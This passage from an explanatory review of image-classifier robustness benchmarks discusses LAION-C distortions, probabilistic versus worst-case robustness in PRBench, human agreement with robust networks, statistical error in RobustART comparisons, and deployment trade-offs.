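LAION-C applies six artificial distortions, each at five strengths, to ImageNet pictures from 16 broad classes such as "bird" and "chair". One distortion rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of small pictures with matching colours, another covers it with stickers, and a third breaks it into bent vertical lines. Across nine networks trained on LAION, the standard deviation of scores was about 27 points on LAION-C and about 10 on older benchmarks. Li and colleagues treat LAION-C's greater difficulty as further evidence that its distortions are unfamiliar, but some of that difficulty is by design, because they set the strengths so that either people or a ViT-B could only guess at the highest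 one.

The fine-tuning experiment, in which a very large ViT trained on LAION was trained further on pictures with the six distortions, gives better evidence that familiarity matters.

| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Light and dark squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |
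| None (clean pictures) | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Average accuracy on the distortions rose from 57% to 88%, but accuracy on clean pictures did not improve. If exposure to distortions during training can add about 30 points, it may also explain some of the high ImageNet-C scores of web-trained networks, although we can't tell from this experiment how much. The contents of a web collection with hundreds of millions of pictures are also harder to check than the similarity between augmentations and test corruptions, which is a concern for networks trained on ImageNet.

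The best of the 58 networks also did well on the new distortions, so exposure is not the whole explanation. Li and colleagues ran 11,400 trials with 19 people in a darkened laboratory and compared the best person with the best network on each distortion. The network did much better on stickers, shapes and light and dark squares, and about as well on the others, except the strongest vertical lines, where people did better. The comparison gives the networks some advantage because it takes the best of 58 networks but the best of only 19 people.

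This criticism undermines comparisons between an ImageNet-trained CNN and a web-trained transformer, but not RobustART's comparisons between networks trained on ImageNet-1K, since those networks all had the same chance of being trained on corrupted pictures.

### Worst case or probability of failure?

An attack shows whether a harmful change exists but gives no indication of how often such a change would occur by chance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, make the case for also measuring probabilistic robustness, which for an image $x$ with label $y$ is

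$$\text{PR}(x,\gamma) = \Pr\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big]$$

where $\delta$ is a random change of size at most $\gamma$. A user who faces sensor noise rather than an attacker might accept a small risk of failure, and worst-case accuracy gives no estimate of that risk.

The two measures can differ greatly. For the linear score used earlier to explain the effect of input size, if all $d$ weights have equal magnitude, the worst change within a given $\ell_\infty$ limit moves the score $\sqrt{3d}$ times as far as a typical random change drawn uniformly from the same range. That is 96 times as far for a CIFAR-10 image and 672 times as far for an image of 224 × 224 pixels.

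Zhang and colleagues trained 229 networks on seven datasets. The table below shows some of their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so 0.03 is close to 8/255. The AutoAttack column covers all test images, and the last two cover only those the network classifies correctly without noise.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Random change, 0.03 | Random change, 0.12 |
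|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 47.1% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% |

The ordinary network fails against every attack but almost never fails under small random noise. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and they cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for methods that target it specifically. Their conclusion depends on leaving out the images that each network misclassifies without noise. Multiplying probabilistic robustness by clean accuracy gives 92.6% for the ordinary network and 83.5% for the adversarially trained one at a noise level of 0.03, so someone who expects only faint noise would lose nine points by choosing the adversarially trained network. At 0.12, the adversarially trained network does better,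 with 79.5% against 44.6%.

If a network makes no errors under $n$ random changes, the usual 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about $3/n$, so the rate could still be 3% after 100 successes. This estimate also applies only to the type of noise sampled. Uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise gave similar results in PRBench, but none of them resembles fog or a different image decoder. PRBench's ImageNet results come from a 50-class subset, so they don't show how RobustART's networks would compare.

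### Do robust networks agree with people?

Adversarial training makes a network ignore small changes that people also ignore, which might suggest that it learns to categorise as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tests this with pictures on which two robust networks disagree. A search program adjusts the input to BigGAN, a program that generates pictures, until network $f$ is confident of one class $a$ and network $g$ of another class $b$. It does so by minimising

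$$-\log f_a(x) - \log g_b(x)$$

where $f_a(x)$ and $g_b(x)$ are the probabilities that the networks give to those classes. The researchers made 1,008 such pictures from four networks, a ResNet-101, ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. Each picture received ten judgements.

On pictures that targeted it, each network matched between 48.6% and 51.3% of people's choices, while the majority view of the other participants matched 85.0% to 86.8%. The four networks had to average 50%, because every human answer agrees with exactly one of the two networks compared on a picture. One network could still have done better than its rivals, but none reliably did. A simulation in the paper shows that a network with human-like judgements would have matched 86% to 88% of choices.

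Tests on 17 other robust networks avoid this constraint because the search did not target those networks. On average, the networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time, a gap of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). The networks' responses therefore have much in common with people's, but would be unusual for a human participant.

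Among these 17 networks, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree more closely with human judgement. This is only weak evidence that robust accuracy and agreement are unrelated, because with so few networks a rank correlation must reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. The study also compares only robust networks, so it does not show whether adversarial training moved them towards or away from human judgement. The results do not contradict the networks' robustness scores, because the generated pictures lie far outside the perturbation budget around any photograph, where adversarial training does not specify the correct class.

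### How much could be chance?

RobustART's test sets are large enough to make one source of error small. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ images, the 95% margin from the choice of images is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The 95% margin of sampling error for ResNet-50's 76.3% accuracy on 50,000 images is about 0.4 points either way. An accuracy of 3.8% on the 7,500 images of ImageNet-A has a similar margin. Li and colleagues chose the size of LAION-C in advance so that a 3% difference between networks would be statistically significant.

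Training is a separate source of error that a larger test set does not reduce. Two runs with different random starting weights give two different networks. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two architectures trained once each has a 95% margin of error of $1.96\sqrt{2}\,s$, or about $2.8s$. If $s$ is half a point, a gap of up to 1.4 points could be due to chance. Tang and colleagues mention no repeated runs or error bars, so $s$ is unknown for their networks, though the omission is understandable in a project that took 20 GPU years. The study of human judgement has the same problem because it had only one trained copy of each network.

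The number of comparisons adds to the risk of mistaking chance differences for real effects. Tang and colleagues tested 44 technique-network pairs and plotted 24 measures for each technique, which gives about 1,050 comparisons. If no technique had any effect, a conventional 5% test would still flag about 50 of them as significant.

The benchmark summaries often state that a technique helped or hurt "in most cases". For the most widely tested techniques, that means most of six networks. If each result were a coin toss, at least four of the six would fall on the same side 69% of the time, and all six would do so 3% of the time. Agreement among four or five networks on a single measure is therefore weak support for a general rule, unless the changes are large. The jump in ViT-B/16's WCAR from 22.3% to 51.7% with half adversarial training is far too large to plausibly be run-to-run variation,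 but a small drop in robustness from dropout may be only that kind of variation.

Counting 49 architectures also overstates the independent evidence about families. The architectures come from ten CNN families, four transformer families and one MLP-Mixer family. Two of the transformer families, ViT and DeiT, have essentially the same design, so a claim about transformers in general relies on about three designs.

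The cause of a difference in robustness scores can be unknown even when the difference is too large to be due to chance. Comparing architectures under the same training recipe shows that the design matters, but not which part of it. A design team that copied a feature from a robust downloaded network might choose one that does not improve robustness, because the network's robustness could have come from its training data.

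### Deployment decisions

Scores are most reliable for ruling networks out. If an attack succeeds on most pictures at a budget that matters to the user, further testing cannot show that the network is safe. A high score justifies only keeping a network on the shortlist, and Croce and colleagues warn that doing well on their benchmark does not guarantee safety in use.

Clean and robust accuracy can also help decide whether adversarial training is worth its cost. Bunzel's averages for ImageNet put robust networks 8.5 points behind ordinary ones on clean images and about 46.7 points ahead under attack at 4/255. Let $q$ be the share of inputs that an attacker alters, and let an error under attack cost $c$ times as much as an ordinary error. The robust network is the better choice when

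$$q > \frac{8.5}{8.5 + 46.7\,c}$$

If all errors are equally harmful, attackers would have to alter more than 15% of all inputs. If an error under attack is 100 times as harmful as one on an unaltered input, the threshold drops to about 0.2%. Robust accuracy is at most 46.7%, so the true thresholds are at least this high.

Some decisions need information that accuracy scores don't include, such as how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues found an average gap between the two of 21 points for robust networks and 4 for an ordinary one, mostly because the robust networks were underconfident. A system that passes pictures to a person whenever the network's confidence is low would therefore pass on many that a robust network had classified correctly. Rescaling the confidences reduced the difference between robust and ordinary networks but did not remove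 it. Robust accuracy also varied widely between classes and was especially low for "deer" under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, so a good average can hide poor accuracy on the class that matters most to a user.

For system noise, published scores are useful mainly as a warning. A network can get a high stability score by being consistently wrong, and the benchmark may not include the user's decoder and resizing method. A user can run a few thousand of their own labelled pictures through the exact software and hardware of the finished product. This takes far less computation than an adversarial test and measures the accuracy the user will get on similar pictures.
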